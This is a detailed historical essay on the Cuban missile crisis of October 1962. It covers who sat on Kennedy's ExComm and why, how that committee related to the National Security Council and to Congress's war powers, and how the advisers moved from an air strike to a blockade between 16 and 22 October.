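# Who sat on Kennedy's ExComm in the Cuban missile crisis, and how late Congress was told

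## The crisis, the National Security Council and the power to make war

The Cuban missile crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviets had secretly begun to install in Cuba. By the usual count it lasted thirteen days, from 16 October, when President John F. Kennedy learned of the missiles, to 28 October, when the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced their removal. Historians commonly describe it as the closest the Cold War came to nuclear war. Kennedy worked out the American response with a small group of advisers, which he formally named the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm) on 22 October. That evening he went on television to announce a naval blockade of Cuba. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Kennedy had told its leaders about the missiles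 less than two hours before he told the public.

### Thirteen days in October

In April 1961 Cuban exiles trained by the United States landed at the Bay of Pigs and failed to overthrow Fidel Castro. The Kennedy administration kept planning against Castro, and in July 1962 Khrushchev and Castro secretly agreed to station Soviet missiles in Cuba to deter another invasion, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, by the State Department's Office of the Historian. On 4 September, when other Soviet arms were already arriving, Kennedy publicly warned against bringing in offensive weapons. Soviet officials repeatedly denied doing so.

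A U-2 reconnaissance aircraft photographed the sites on 14 October. Analysts studying the pictures counted fourteen canvas-covered trailers, each 67 feet long. When Kennedy asked how they knew that these were medium-range missiles, he was told that their length matched missiles the Soviet Union had shown in its May Day parades. The missiles could reach at least a third of the continental United States, as James Lindsay writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *JFK Learns That Soviet Missiles Are in Cuba*, and Soviet crews were also building sites for a longer-range type.

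The advisers were alarmed by how soon the missiles might be ready as well as by how close they were. The analysts could find no nuclear warheads, but they told Kennedy that crews could mount warheads within hours of receiving them, and nobody could say when the sites would be ready to fire. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, argued that any air strike had to come before then, because surviving missiles might be launched at the East Coast. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), conceded that a strike would not destroy them all. Kennedy also assumed that the Soviet Union would move against West Berlin if he attacked Cuba. The advisers therefore did not know how long they had to act, and a strike either before or after the missiles were ready could plausibly lead to general war.

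The main dates are these:

- **14 October:** A U-2 photographs the missile sites.
- **16 October:** McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, brings Kennedy the news at about 8:45 a.m. The advisers meet for the first time shortly before noon.
- **18 October:** Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, visits Kennedy and maintains that Soviet aid to Cuba is defensive.
- **20 and 21 October:** The National Security Council meets in secret, first on the options and then on the draft of a presidential speech.
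- **22 October:** Kennedy creates the ExComm, meets the leaders of Congress and announces the blockade, which he calls a "quarantine".
- **24 October:** Khrushchev calls it an act of aggression and says that Soviet ships will proceed. Over this day and the next, some turn back.
- **26 October:** Khrushchev writes to Kennedy suggesting a settlement built on an American promise not to invade Cuba.
- **27 October:** A second message demands that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Soviet air defences shoot down a U-2 over Cuba. Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately tells the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters will go, but not as part of any public deal.
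- **28 October:** Khrushchev announces that the Soviet Union will dismantle its missiles.
- **20 November:** The United States ends the quarantine, after the Soviet Union agrees to withdraw its bombers from Cuba as well.

Accounts differ slightly on when the crisis began. The Office of the Historian says the photographs reached the White House on 15 October. Bromley Smith (1988), who was executive secretary of the National Security Council under Kennedy and wrote a history of its organisation, says they reached senior officials late that evening and the president on the morning of 16 October. Smith's account is more precise, and counting from 16 October makes 22 October the seventh day.

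### The council behind the committee

The National Security Council (NSC) was fifteen years old in 1962. Before the Second World War, presidents coordinated diplomacy and military policy themselves, with informal help. Franklin Roosevelt ran the war largely through the Joint Chiefs and a few trusted aides, while committees multiplied between the departments. Many of those committees advised the president's advisers rather than the president himself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2011). In 1945 the Secretary of the Navy, James Forrestal, asked the banker Ferdinand Eberstadt what should replace this arrangement. Eberstadt proposed a permanent council, and Congress created one in the National Security Act of 1947 to advise the president on integrating domestic, foreign and military policy.

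The act originally gave seats on the council to the president, the Secretaries of State, Defense, Army, Navy and Air Force, and the head of a board for wartime resources. In 1949 Congress removed the three service secretaries and added the vice president. When Kennedy took office, the council had five members by law: the president, the vice president, the Secretaries of State and Defense, and the director of civil and defence mobilisation. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Director of Central Intelligence attended as statutory advisers, and no member of Congress had a seat.

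Congress could decide who sat on the council but could not make a president use it. Harry Truman, who signed the act, disliked having legislators choose his advisers. He attended the first meeting and then only 10 of the next 55, according to the White House's *History of the National Security Council, 1947-1997*. Dwight Eisenhower, by contrast, chaired 329 of 366 meetings. Under him, a Planning Board refined policy papers before they reached the council, and an Operations Coordinating Board followed up on the decisions.

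Kennedy dismantled most of this machinery. A Senate subcommittee under Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, had spent 1960 and 1961 attacking it as slow, crowded and prone to compromise, and Kennedy largely agreed. Within weeks of taking office he abolished the Operations Coordinating Board and its 45 working groups. Bundy never convened the Planning Board, so it lapsed. Kennedy told a television interviewer in April 1961 that high matters of national security were harder to decide in a wider group. After the first six months the council met about once a month. It met 49 times under Kennedy according to the White House history, or 45 according to Smith, and either total is low by Eisenhower's standard. Bundy wrote to Jackson in September 1961 that the council was only advisory and that the president made the decisions.

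The ExComm was only partly a product of this loosening. Eisenhower had also handled emergencies, among them Suez in 1956 and Lebanon in 1958, by telephone and in small meetings outside the council. But Kennedy did most ordinary business that way too, and had given the national security adviser a much larger part in it.

The small-group method had already failed once, at the Bay of Pigs. In the spring of 1961, Kennedy discussed the invasion plan every few days with a small, restricted group, never in a formal NSC meeting. The presidential assistant Arthur Schlesinger later wrote that the White House staff in the room had failed to protect the president. Smith doubted that more formal procedures would have changed the decision, and put more weight on a new president and advisers who barely knew one another. Afterwards Kennedy brought General Taylor into the White House as a military adviser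 but did not bring back the old boards. The staff built the Situation Room to receive cables from State, Defense and the CIA.

### Declaring war and commanding the forces

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and to raise and support the armed forces. Article II makes the president their commander in chief. The division between these powers dates to a short debate at the Constitutional Convention of 1787, which the Congressional Research Service (Congress's nonpartisan research staff) reconstructs in *The Declare War Clause, Part 2* (2024).

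The draft before the delegates gave Congress the power to "make" war. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina objected that the House of Representatives was too large for the quick deliberation that war required, and wanted to leave the matter to the Senate. Pierce Butler, also of South Carolina, wanted to give the power to the president. James Madison and Elbridge Gerry moved instead to replace "make" with "declare", which would leave the president free to repel sudden attacks. Roger Sherman feared that the new word narrowed Congress's role too much. George Mason supported the change, and said that the president could not be trusted with the power of war and that it should be harder to enter a war than to leave one. The motion passed eight states to one. Later in the convention, Nathaniel Gorham pointed out a further check, which was that the legislature would control the money needed to carry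 on a war.

Pinckney's worry about speed matters most for 1962, and the convention addressed it only for the case of an attack. Scholars and officials still generally agree that a president may use force to repel one. Whether a president may send forces into a hostile situation abroad without authority from Congress has long been disputed, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The War Powers Resolution*. The missiles in Cuba did not fit clearly into either case, because nobody had attacked the United States, but the weapons might soon have made an attack possible at very short notice. Kennedy could also point to a resolution on Cuba that Congress had passed that autumn, and to the Rio Treaty, a defence pact among the American states.

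In a blockade, a navy closes another country's coast by force. It stops ships of every flag, including neutral ones, and may seize any that try to get through. International law traditionally allowed this only to states at war, so blockading a country in peacetime was an act of war. The administration therefore called Kennedy's measure a "quarantine" to distinguish it from a blockade, which presupposed a state of war. According to the Office of the Historian, the word also helped the United States win the support of the Organization of American States, the regional body to which most countries of the hemisphere belonged.

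The term "quarantine" was partly justified, because the operation was aimed at offensive weapons and the navy let through ships it stopped and found to be carrying none. But it still relied on warships threatening force against foreign vessels on the open sea, and Khrushchev kept calling it a blockade. In 1973, a House committee drafting rules on the use of force named the Cuban quarantine as the kind of action a president would have to report to Congress, because it carried some risk of fighting even though none had begun.

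### Consultation and notification

Consulting Congress means asking for its advice while that advice could still change the plan, whereas notifying it means reporting a decision already made. The two are easy to confuse from outside, since in either case the president may talk to senior legislators in the Cabinet Room before any ship has moved.

In its 1973 report on the bill that became the War Powers Resolution, which now governs such cases, the House committee said consultation meant more than "merely being informed". A decision had to be pending, and the president had to ask members for their advice and, where appropriate, their approval. The president also had to take part in person and share all the relevant information. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), separate sections of the law require the president to consult Congress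 beforehand "in every possible instance" and to report in writing within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities.

Presidents have not always accepted the distinction between informing Congress and consulting it. In 1975 Gerald Ford's administration held that it had consulted Congress about several military operations because Ford had directed that congressional leaders be told before the operations began. The prevailing view in Congress was that a president had to ask for its opinion and consider it before deciding.

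Kennedy's record includes one case of consultation, or close to it, and one of notification. On 4 April 1961, about two weeks before the Bay of Pigs landing, Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, attended one of the secret planning meetings with the president. Fulbright argued against the plan while the decision was still open, though Kennedy went ahead with it. In the missile crisis, Smith records that the NSC agreed on "consultations with Congressional leaders" at its meeting of 22 October 1962. The council had already spent the previous day going over the speech in which Kennedy would announce what he was going to do, so this was notification under the committee's later definition.

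### Tapes, minutes and memoirs

Few government decisions of the period were recorded so closely. In the summer of 1962 Kennedy had a secret taping system installed in the White House, probably to help him write a memoir. *The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy*, in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, reports that the system captured all or part of every ExComm meeting of the crisis. The historian Sheldon Stern, who has written three books on the recordings, says that advisers repeatedly disagreed with the president, at times almost rudely, though the tone was otherwise calm and businesslike.

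Kennedy's tapes are weakest on the days before 22 October, when they would be most useful for this subject. The ExComm did not exist until that date, and by then Kennedy had already chosen a blockade. In the preceding days the advisers often met without him at the State Department, where he had no microphones. The formal NSC meeting of 20 October, held in the White House living quarters, also went unrecorded. Kennedy did tape his meeting with the leaders of Congress on 22 October, so what they said is much better documented than how the advisers first came round to a blockade.

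Stern argues in the History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)* that anyone who transcribes a recording has to judge what the speakers said, and so in effect writes a new source. The published volumes include lists of corrections, and the audio is the authority for any disputed phrase.

The official minutes fill some of the gaps. They are good evidence of who attended, which papers the group considered and what the president decided, but they are less reliable on how an argument went, because the note-taker condensed hours of talk into a few tidy pages. John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, also dictated valuable memoranda soon after many of the meetings, including some that nobody taped. But he had an interest in how the crisis was remembered, because he had suspected since August that the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba.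 He was also away on the first day, when his deputy, General Marshall Carter, took his place.

Memoirs need the most care. The best known, Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*, was published in 1969, after his death, and shaped the popular picture of the crisis for decades. It presents him as an early opponent of a surprise attack who passed his brother a note on the first day that read, "I now know how Tojo felt when he was planning Pearl Harbor." Stern holds that the tapes prove the book unreliable as an account of the meetings. The recording from the evening of 16 October supports him. In it, Robert Kennedy wonders aloud whether the United States could find a pretext for going into Cuba, perhaps through its base at Guantánamo Bay or the sinking of a ship. A tape cannot disprove a written note, and he may well have held both thoughts on the same day, but the book includes only the one that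 flattered him. Where *Thirteen Days* and a recording disagree about what somebody said, the recording is the better evidence. Where the book is the only source, its claims are best treated as one participant's later version.

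## Who sat on the ExComm and how they were chosen

Kennedy created the ExComm on 22 October 1962 with a two-paragraph memorandum, *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (NSAM 196; Kennedy, 1962). It made him chairman and listed twelve other regular members by office. Most of the men had already been advising him for days. Five of the twelve held offices that the law already tied to the National Security Council, and Kennedy chose the other seven himself.

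### The twelve members

In the table, a statutory member had a seat on the NSC by law, while a statutory adviser had a legal role advising it but no seat.

| Office | Holder in October 1962 | Basis of the seat | Confirmed by the Senate in that office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice President | Lyndon Johnson | Statutory member | Not applicable (elected) |
| Secretary of State | Dean Rusk | Statutory member | Yes |
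| Secretary of Defense | Robert McNamara | Statutory member | Yes |
| Secretary of the Treasury | Douglas Dillon | President's choice | Yes |
| Attorney General | Robert Kennedy | President's choice | Yes |
| Director of Central Intelligence | John McCone | Statutory adviser | Yes |
| Under Secretary of State | George Ball | President's choice | Yes |
| Deputy Secretary of Defense | Roswell Gilpatric | President's choice | Yes |
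| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | General Maxwell Taylor | Statutory adviser | Yes |
| Ambassador-at-Large | Llewellyn Thompson | President's choice | Unclear; confirmed earlier as ambassador in Moscow |
| Special Counsel to the President | Theodore Sorensen | President's choice | No (White House staff) |
| Special Assistant for National Security Affairs | McGeorge Bundy | President's choice | No (White House staff) |

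The third column follows Smith, who sorted those present at Kennedy's first NSC meeting, in February 1961, into statutory members, statutory advisers and invited officials. Dillon and Bundy were among the invited officials. Stephen Plotkin, an archivist at the Kennedy Library, points out that the National Security Act gave presidents some latitude to bring in other senior officials. Including people with no statutory role was therefore not new.

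The Senate had confirmed at least eight of the twelve members in the offices that brought them onto the committee, including Taylor, who had become chairman of the Joint Chiefs only on 1 October. Bundy, who ran the committee from day to day, had never needed a confirmation vote. The power to confirm officeholders gave senators no say in which ones the president invited onto the committee and no knowledge of what they told him there.

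The memorandum that Kennedy signed lists twelve members besides himself, but several later accounts get the membership wrong. Smith's printed copy omits the Under Secretary of State and the Deputy Secretary of Defense, which leaves ten names. The website History in Pieces makes the same mistake and lists Ball and Gilpatric as visitors. Plotkin has the right number but replaces Taylor with his predecessor, General Lyman Lemnitzer. A catalogue entry for a television interview with Bundy refers to a handpicked group of nineteen men, presumably because it includes some of the regular visitors.

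The National Security Council (1962) minutes list eleven of the twelve members at its secret meeting on 20 October. The minutes for 21 October list the same eleven. Only Vice President Johnson missed both meetings. Kennedy therefore gave a title to a group he was already using and added the vice president, who was already a statutory member of the NSC.

Bundy told Kennedy that November that the NSC had seemed "much too cumbersome" for intensive use. Writers often describe the ExComm as a smaller version of the NSC, which is true of attendance at meetings but not of legal membership. The NSC had five members by law, and the ExComm had thirteen, counting the president. But the council seldom met as five people, and its minutes list 22 people on 20 October and 24 on 21 October.

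### The statutory member Kennedy left out

Edward McDermott, a lawyer from Dubuque, Iowa, directed the Office of Emergency Planning, which prepared the civilian side of the government for disasters and nuclear war. He attended the NSC meetings on 20 and 21 October, but Kennedy left him off the ExComm on 22 October.

McDermott was the only statutory member of the NSC whom Kennedy did not put on the ExComm. Congress had given his seat in 1947 to the head of a board for wartime resources, and it passed from agency to agency as presidents reorganised that work. *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1958* (1958), which Eisenhower sent to Congress, merged two agencies and gave the seat to the director of the new one, whose appointment required the Senate's consent. By the time of the crisis, the agency had become the Office of Emergency Planning. The Kennedy Library's entry for an oral history by McDermott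 (1964) likewise describes him as a member of the National Security Council from 1962 to 1965. The seat lasted until *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973) abolished it during Richard Nixon's presidency.

No known document gives Kennedy's or Bundy's explanation for this. One possible reason is McDermott's job. *Executive Order 11051*, which Kennedy had signed that September, made him responsible for non-military plans to keep the government running, allocate resources and recover after an attack. He had to prepare in case the ExComm's policy failed, and that work was more than enough to occupy him.

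McDermott had also come late to the crisis. *Half a century ago, world perched on brink of nuclear war* (2012), an article that draws on his journal, describes 20 October as his first involvement. At about noon he was asked to attend a White House meeting that afternoon and told to dress casually. The participants were to arrive in different cars by different routes. His recollections need some care. He remembered twelve people sitting silently while Kennedy made up his mind, but the minutes list 21 people besides the president. After the meeting he began preparing to evacuate the president and hundreds of officials. His staff told congressional leaders where helicopters would collect them, and that the shelters had no room for their families. When he briefed Chief Justice Earl Warren, Warren replied that the justices would not go without their families.

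Either explanation is plausible, and both may be true. There is little sign that Kennedy wanted to punish or exclude McDermott personally. McDermott had coordinated Kennedy's 1960 campaign in Iowa, and Bundy included his office among the recipients of a later order, preserved in CIA files as *Establishment of Subcommittee on Communications* (1962). McDermott's absence from NSAM 196's address list proves little, because five of the actual members are not on it either.

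McDermott kept his seat on the NSC despite being left off the ExComm, but the seat meant little once Kennedy moved the daily business to the new committee. Although Congress could require the council to include a particular official, Kennedy could take a problem to a committee without him.

### Why Kennedy wanted these men

Smith described the group that began work on 16 October as the president's "de facto choice of individuals", though many of the choices were nearly automatic. Almost any president facing Soviet missiles would have called in the Secretaries of State and Defense, the intelligence chief and the senior general. Kennedy's own preferences are easier to see in the seven members without a statutory role.

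Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were chosen more because the president trusted them than because of their offices. An attorney general did not ordinarily deal with missiles or naval operations, and Sorensen was the president's counsel and speechwriter. Robert Kennedy first attended an NSC meeting on 22 April 1961, just after the Bay of Pigs landing failed. At that meeting the president also announced that Taylor was joining him as an adviser. The failure had therefore given two of the most influential men on the ExComm their places in national security policy. In his introduction to Robert Kennedy's memoir, McNamara credits him with much of the organising of the advisers in October 1962, though McNamara was writing a tribute.

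The Bay of Pigs had also changed who held the statutory advisers' posts. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, and Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, were in the group that considered the invasion plan in early 1961. By October 1962 McCone and Taylor had replaced them. Rusk, McNamara and Bundy had stayed on, and by then they had worked with Kennedy for 21 months instead of a few weeks. Bundy, quoted by Smith, blamed the 1961 failure on how little the participants knew one another. If he was right, the extra time together may have helped as much as the new appointments.

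Robert Kennedy (1969) wrote in *Thirteen Days* that the president's senior officials had been almost unanimous in supporting the Bay of Pigs plan, or at least that nobody opposed to it had spoken up. He later proposed, as a result, that someone should argue the opposite case whenever no one did so unprompted. He also recalled that officials tried to keep people with different views out of meetings, and that the president enlarged the meetings when he noticed. In the missile crisis, he wrote, the president wanted people "who raised questions, who criticized", whatever their rank.

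The minutes of 20 October support part of this, since the advisers disagreed openly in front of Kennedy about a blockade and an air strike. It is more doubtful that he picked them for their disagreements, because on the morning of 16 October nobody had a settled position on the newly discovered missiles, and several people changed their minds during the week. Kennedy seems more likely to have gathered people whose judgement he valued, and then not dismissed anyone for dissenting.

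The president also chose officials below the heads of departments. Robert Kennedy argued that a president needed to hear from lower-ranking officials because facts could be lost or changed as they passed through several people to a Cabinet officer. Ball and Gilpatric, the second-ranking officials at State and Defense, were regular members alongside their chiefs. Including deputies also helped because Rusk had other duties and often missed the advisers' meetings. With Thompson and Taylor, the two departments had three members each.

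Thompson was there for his knowledge of the Soviet Union, and nobody else on the list had the same experience of it. At first Charles Bohlen, another former ambassador to Moscow, filled this role, but he left almost at once to become ambassador to France. Thompson, who had only recently come home from Moscow and knew Khrushchev personally, took his place. On 21 October, while discussing the draft of his television speech, Kennedy asked whether to blame Khrushchev by name. Thompson answered that doing so would make it harder for Khrushchev to reverse course, but was still more likely to produce a good result. Robert Kennedy, a friend of Thompson's, later called his predictions about the Russians "uncannily accurate".

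It is harder to judge whether party affected Kennedy's choices. Dillon and McCone were Republicans who had served under Eisenhower, Dillon in the State Department and McCone as head of the Atomic Energy Commission. Their presence made the committee look bipartisan two weeks before the midterm elections, which Kennedy probably welcomed, but there is no direct evidence that he chose either man for that reason. McCone had a claim to attend as Director of Central Intelligence, whatever his party. Dillon had no such claim, so he is more likely to have been chosen for party balance, but Robert Kennedy attributes his place to the president's respect for his wisdom. Bundy counted both men among those who shared the new administration's impatience with Eisenhower's boards and staff papers. Both had accepted jobs from Kennedy, and they had neither the authority to speak for the Republican leaders in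 Congress nor a request to do so.

### Officials who attended without being members

Membership and attendance came apart on the committee's first day. McCone's record of one of the two meetings on 23 October, printed as the State Department's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*, has the Deputy Under Secretary of State present but not Rusk, Dillon or Sorensen. Over time another 59 people received clearance to attend, by Plotkin's count. Most of them came for a particular subject. The more important visitors, including those who took part before 22 October, were these:

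- Paul Nitze was Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs, the Pentagon's link to foreign policy. On 21 October Kennedy asked him to study how the United States might withdraw its missiles from Turkey and Italy, and he later led the planning for Berlin.
- U. Alexis Johnson, the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs, had been among the advisers from the start and handled the diplomatic side with Rusk and Ball.
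- Edwin Martin, the Assistant Secretary of State for Latin America, organised the effort to win the support of Latin American governments. He warned Kennedy that going to the United Nations first would weaken the Organization of American States.
- Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, came down from New York to work out how to present the American case there and what a settlement might include.
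- Donald Wilson was deputy director of the United States Information Agency, which ran the government's broadcasting and publicity abroad. He stood in for its director, Edward R. Murrow, who was ill. Kennedy told him to go ahead with a plan to beam television to Cuba from a ship, because the Cuban authorities were jamming other signals.
- Walt Rostow, who appears in the State Department's *List of Persons* as both Counselor of the department and chairman of its Policy Planning Council, worked on longer-range plans.
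- Ray Cline and Arthur Lundahl of the CIA explained the intelligence and the photographs.
- Kenneth O'Donnell, who managed the president's appointments, attended on 20 October. Robert Kennedy lists him among the people whom the president trusted to ask awkward questions.
- Bromley Smith kept the notes and managed the papers, and took no part in the policy discussions.

Nitze, Johnson and Martin all spent more time on the problem before 22 October than the vice president did. Members were expected to attend meetings, but the ExComm took no votes, and its members did not have exclusive access to the president.

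### Acheson, Lovett and McCloy

Three of the participants held no regular government post when the crisis began. Dean Acheson had been Secretary of State and Robert Lovett Secretary of Defense, both under Truman, and John McCloy had been American High Commissioner in Germany after World War II.

Kennedy had used Acheson in this way before. In spring 1961 the NSC discussed Acheson's report on NATO and the Atlantic countries, and he also reviewed Berlin policy for the president. Smith (1970), in *Bromley Smith Oral History Interview*, remembered him presenting the Berlin review. Kennedy interrupted twice with questions. The second time, Acheson replied that he had meant to reach the point later but would answer now if the president wanted, and he said it so sharply that Kennedy burst out laughing. A serving official might well have answered more carefully.

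Acheson joined the advisers during the first week of the missile crisis and argued hard for an air strike. Robert Kennedy admired him and wrote that he disagreed "with some trepidation". Acheson is not listed as a participant in the meetings on 20 or 21 October. By the second meeting, the administration had arranged for him to brief the French president, Charles de Gaulle, and the NATO council, and he went abroad to explain the policy chosen over the air strike.

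Lovett appears less in the record. The minutes for 21 October list only him under "Others" and record no remark of his, though he may have spoken. He was an odd choice for a large meeting, because he had told Senator Jackson's subcommittee that officials wrongly assumed a right to take part in any decision that might affect their work, and had called the resulting committees the "foulup factor".

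McCloy began as an adviser with no office, but his part came mostly later and was more official. McCone's note of the ExComm meeting on 26 October, the State Department's *Memorandum for the file, October 26* (1962), records that all the members attended, along with Stevenson and McCloy. Three days later, after Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles, Kennedy made McCloy chairman of a committee to handle the details of the settlement. By then McCloy belonged to the American mission to the United Nations, and the negotiations became his full-time job.

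Robert Kennedy gave a good reason for bringing in people like Acheson and Lovett. He wrote that the presidency had "almost a cowering effect" and that he had often seen officials adjust their advice to suit the president. He and a Cabinet officer once agreed on a recommendation, but a few minutes later the officer saw that the president preferred the opposite and argued energetically for it. Acheson and Lovett had already held the highest posts they were likely to hold, so they had no careers to protect.

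That freedom also had a drawback. A Cabinet secretary who recommended an air strike would have to help carry it out and could expect to defend it to congressional committees afterwards, while Acheson had no such duty. Any Senate vote on any of the three had taken place years earlier, for another office. They were not outsiders in any broader sense, because all three had helped make American foreign policy in the 1940s and early 1950s. They could draw on long experience to question Kennedy's officials, but that experience was much like the officials' own.

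### Who was missing

No member of Congress sat on the ExComm or appears in the minutes of 20 and 21 October. Kennedy had let Senator Fulbright into a planning meeting before the Bay of Pigs, so he had no fixed rule against including legislators. The changes he made after that failure brought in more argument from current and former members of the executive branch, but no one from Congress.

The heads of the individual armed services were absent too. By law the Joint Chiefs as a body advised the NSC, but on the ExComm Taylor spoke for all of them. Kennedy met the chiefs separately during the first week, and Admiral George Anderson, the Chief of Naval Operations, came to the NSC on 21 October to explain how the Navy would stop ships. According to Robert Kennedy, the president was distressed that the military representatives, with the notable exception of Taylor, mostly gave so little thought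 to the consequences of what they proposed.

Robert Kennedy may have been too kind to Taylor in his memoir. He also recalled that at the meeting of 20 October a member of the Joint Chiefs, whom he did not name, argued that the United States could use nuclear weapons. Taylor is the only member of the Joint Chiefs on the attendance list for that day. According to the minutes, he said he did not share McNamara's fear that using nuclear weapons in Cuba would provoke a nuclear attack on the United States. If Robert Kennedy meant that remark, he had been shocked by the same general he singled out for praise. Although the other chiefs were left out, Taylor reported their preference for an air strike to the group.

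No women sat on the committee, and none were among the 21 additional participants whom History in Pieces names. The members also came from a narrow range of backgrounds. Rusk had come to office from the presidency of the Rockefeller Foundation and McNamara from that of the Ford Motor Company. Dillon had been an investment banker and Bundy a dean at Harvard, while Ball and Gilpatric were lawyers from prominent firms. Some members, especially McNamara and Robert Kennedy, were new to foreign policy, so the term "foreign-policy elite" fits them less well. But nobody had come from a trade union, a state government or a city within range of the missiles. The president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had attended the NSC meeting of February 1961 but was not a member of the committee.

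For the question of Congress, the ExComm's most important gap was in its independence from Kennedy. His advisers argued with him, sometimes fiercely, but he could dismiss any of them except Vice President Johnson. A Senate committee chairman would not have depended on the president's approval to keep his place.

### What the committee was for

In NSAM 196, Kennedy gave the committee's purpose as "effective conduct of the operations of the Executive Branch in the current crisis". From 23 October it would meet in the Cabinet Room at 10 a.m. every day until further notice, and it would settle its other arrangements at the first meeting. The memorandum does not mention votes, a quorum or relations with Congress. The wording suits a body meant to manage a decision already taken.

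Bundy drafted the text. According to Smith's oral history, Bundy did not want it to seem to transfer the departments' responsibilities to the White House. McCone and McNamara had strong ideas about the committee's design. Smith thought McNamara wanted a body that would do all the thinking and then recommend a course to the president, which Kennedy would not accept. This helps explain why the president chaired the committee himself. During the previous week the advisers had often met without him and, if Robert Kennedy is right, without any chairman.

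The committee kept closely to its timetable at first. It met ten times in the six days from 23 to 28 October, including three times on 27 October, and usually started at ten in the morning. McCone normally opened with the latest intelligence. Rusk then reported on diplomacy and McNamara on military questions, including the quarantine and the reconnaissance flights. The rest of the meeting covered subjects such as instructions for overseas broadcasts, press leaks and civil defence. Kennedy made decisions during the meetings. Bundy later joked that his main contribution had been to keep a large amount of excellent advice from reaching the president, who needed time to think.

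Three subcommittees took on work that the full committee could not do in its daily meetings. Nitze led one on Berlin, where Kennedy expected the Soviet Union to retaliate, and Rostow led one on advance planning. The third, under William Orrick, a Deputy Under Secretary of State, was to make the government's worldwide communications fast, reliable and secure. In the 26 October order that created it, kept in the CIA files, Bundy told Orrick to report to the president at once if any agency resisted. The same day, Kennedy suggested that General Edward Lansdale's organisation, which ran covert operations against Castro, might also become a subcommittee, but Smith lists only the other three.

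McCloy's group, the Coordinating Committee, was created on 29 October, according to the ExComm's record of action for that day, summarised in the State Department's *October 29, 1962*. Ball and Gilpatric also served on it. It connected the ExComm with the talks in New York between American negotiators, Soviet representatives and the acting Secretary-General of the United Nations. Kennedy dissolved it on 11 January 1963, along with the subcommittees on Berlin and advance planning.

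The subcommittees' influence is unclear. Smith told his interviewer that he had expressed dismay when they appeared, and that Bundy left him with the impression that they were not very important. Their members worked day and night and produced many papers, but Smith did not credit the subcommittees with any particular decision.

The ExComm continued to meet after the crisis. It met with the president 42 times before it stopped on 29 March 1963, and also discussed Brazil, the Congo and a proposed nuclear force for NATO. In August 1963 Rusk and McNamara wanted to revive it, but Bundy advised Kennedy against it. He wrote that the committee was good for major decisions involving several departments, less good for routine coordination, and no use for planning ahead "except during the extraordinary week of October 16-22". The ExComm did not yet exist for almost all of that week. Kennedy's advisers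 were meeting informally, much of the time without him, and no memorandum had established the group or fixed its membership.

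## How the blockade was decided between 16 and 22 October

An attack on the missile sites was the leading option when Kennedy's advisers first met on 16 October. By the afternoon of 20 October most of them wanted to begin with a blockade, and Kennedy chose one that day at a formal meeting of the National Security Council. The council met again on 21 October to settle the details. It is harder to say how much the advisers persuaded Kennedy and how much he persuaded them, because he did not record two of the most important meetings, late on 18 October and on the afternoon of 20 October.

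### From an air strike to a blockade, 16 to 18 October

On the first morning, Rusk set out two courses, a sudden strike on the missile base or several days of building up pressure, according to the JFK Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings, October 16, 1962* (2012), a transcript of that day's recordings. The second course included alerting the allies, having the Organization of American States demand an inspection, and warning Castro through the Canadian ambassador that the Soviet Union was preparing Cuba for "destruction or betrayal". Rusk would also have cut Cuba's links with the outside world, but without a forcible blockade for the time being. The historians Naftali and Zelikow, in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, record that the Pentagon team then left to study an air strike and a possible invasion. Rusk's department studied how to act without surprising the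 allies and losing their support.

Kennedy spent most of 17 October campaigning in Connecticut, and the advisers met without him. Naftali and Zelikow (2001), in *The Presidential Recordings*, their annotated edition of the tapes, date the first detailed discussion of a blockade to that afternoon. Acheson called for a prompt air strike with no negotiation beforehand. At a second session, which ran until nearly midnight, Rusk also supported a strike without prior negotiation, and Taylor and McCone agreed with him. Bohlen wanted to send an ultimatum first. Thompson, Martin and Gilpatric preferred a complete blockade with a declaration of war. Robert Kennedy closed the evening by summing up the main options, which apparently were:

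- an ultimatum to Khrushchev, followed by a strike
- a limited strike without warning to the Soviet Union, but with notice to key allies
- a political warning, followed by a naval blockade and readiness to do more
- a large strike after some political preparation
- an immediate invasion

Only one of the five began with a blockade.

New photographs on the morning of 18 October at first made the advisers more inclined to attack. Analysts had found launch sites for missiles with about twice the range of those already identified, and the Joint Chiefs now unanimously favoured an invasion. At eleven o'clock McNamara took Kennedy through five plans of attack. The smallest needed 52 sorties (flights by one aircraft) and the largest 2,002, as a prelude to invasion. McNamara advised against the two smallest because analysts kept finding new targets and a small strike would leave aircraft in Cuba that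 could hit Guantánamo or the East Coast. He said that if the United States used force, it should consider nothing less than a full invasion, and then only if no nuclear weapons in Cuba were ready for use.

This reasoning helped make the case for a blockade, because if small strikes were not enough, the alternative was a very large attack. McNamara thought an extensive air strike would kill at least several hundred Soviet citizens and that Khrushchev would have to respond strongly. Thompson called the killing of Russians "by far the strongest argument" against striking.

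Ball objected on moral as well as diplomatic grounds. He compared an unannounced strike to Pearl Harbor, first in a memorandum written overnight and again at the meeting. Robert Kennedy told his brother that Ball had "a hell of a good point". He said Americans had spent fifteen years fearing a Soviet first strike and would now be launching one against a small country. The United States could have warned Khrushchev before attacking, but Dillon could not see what a warning would achieve beyond improving America's reputation, because nobody could trust the reply. McCone expected it to trap the United States in negotiations. A blockade avoided part of this dilemma because it gave Khrushchev time to back down without requiring the United States to announce the hour of an attack.

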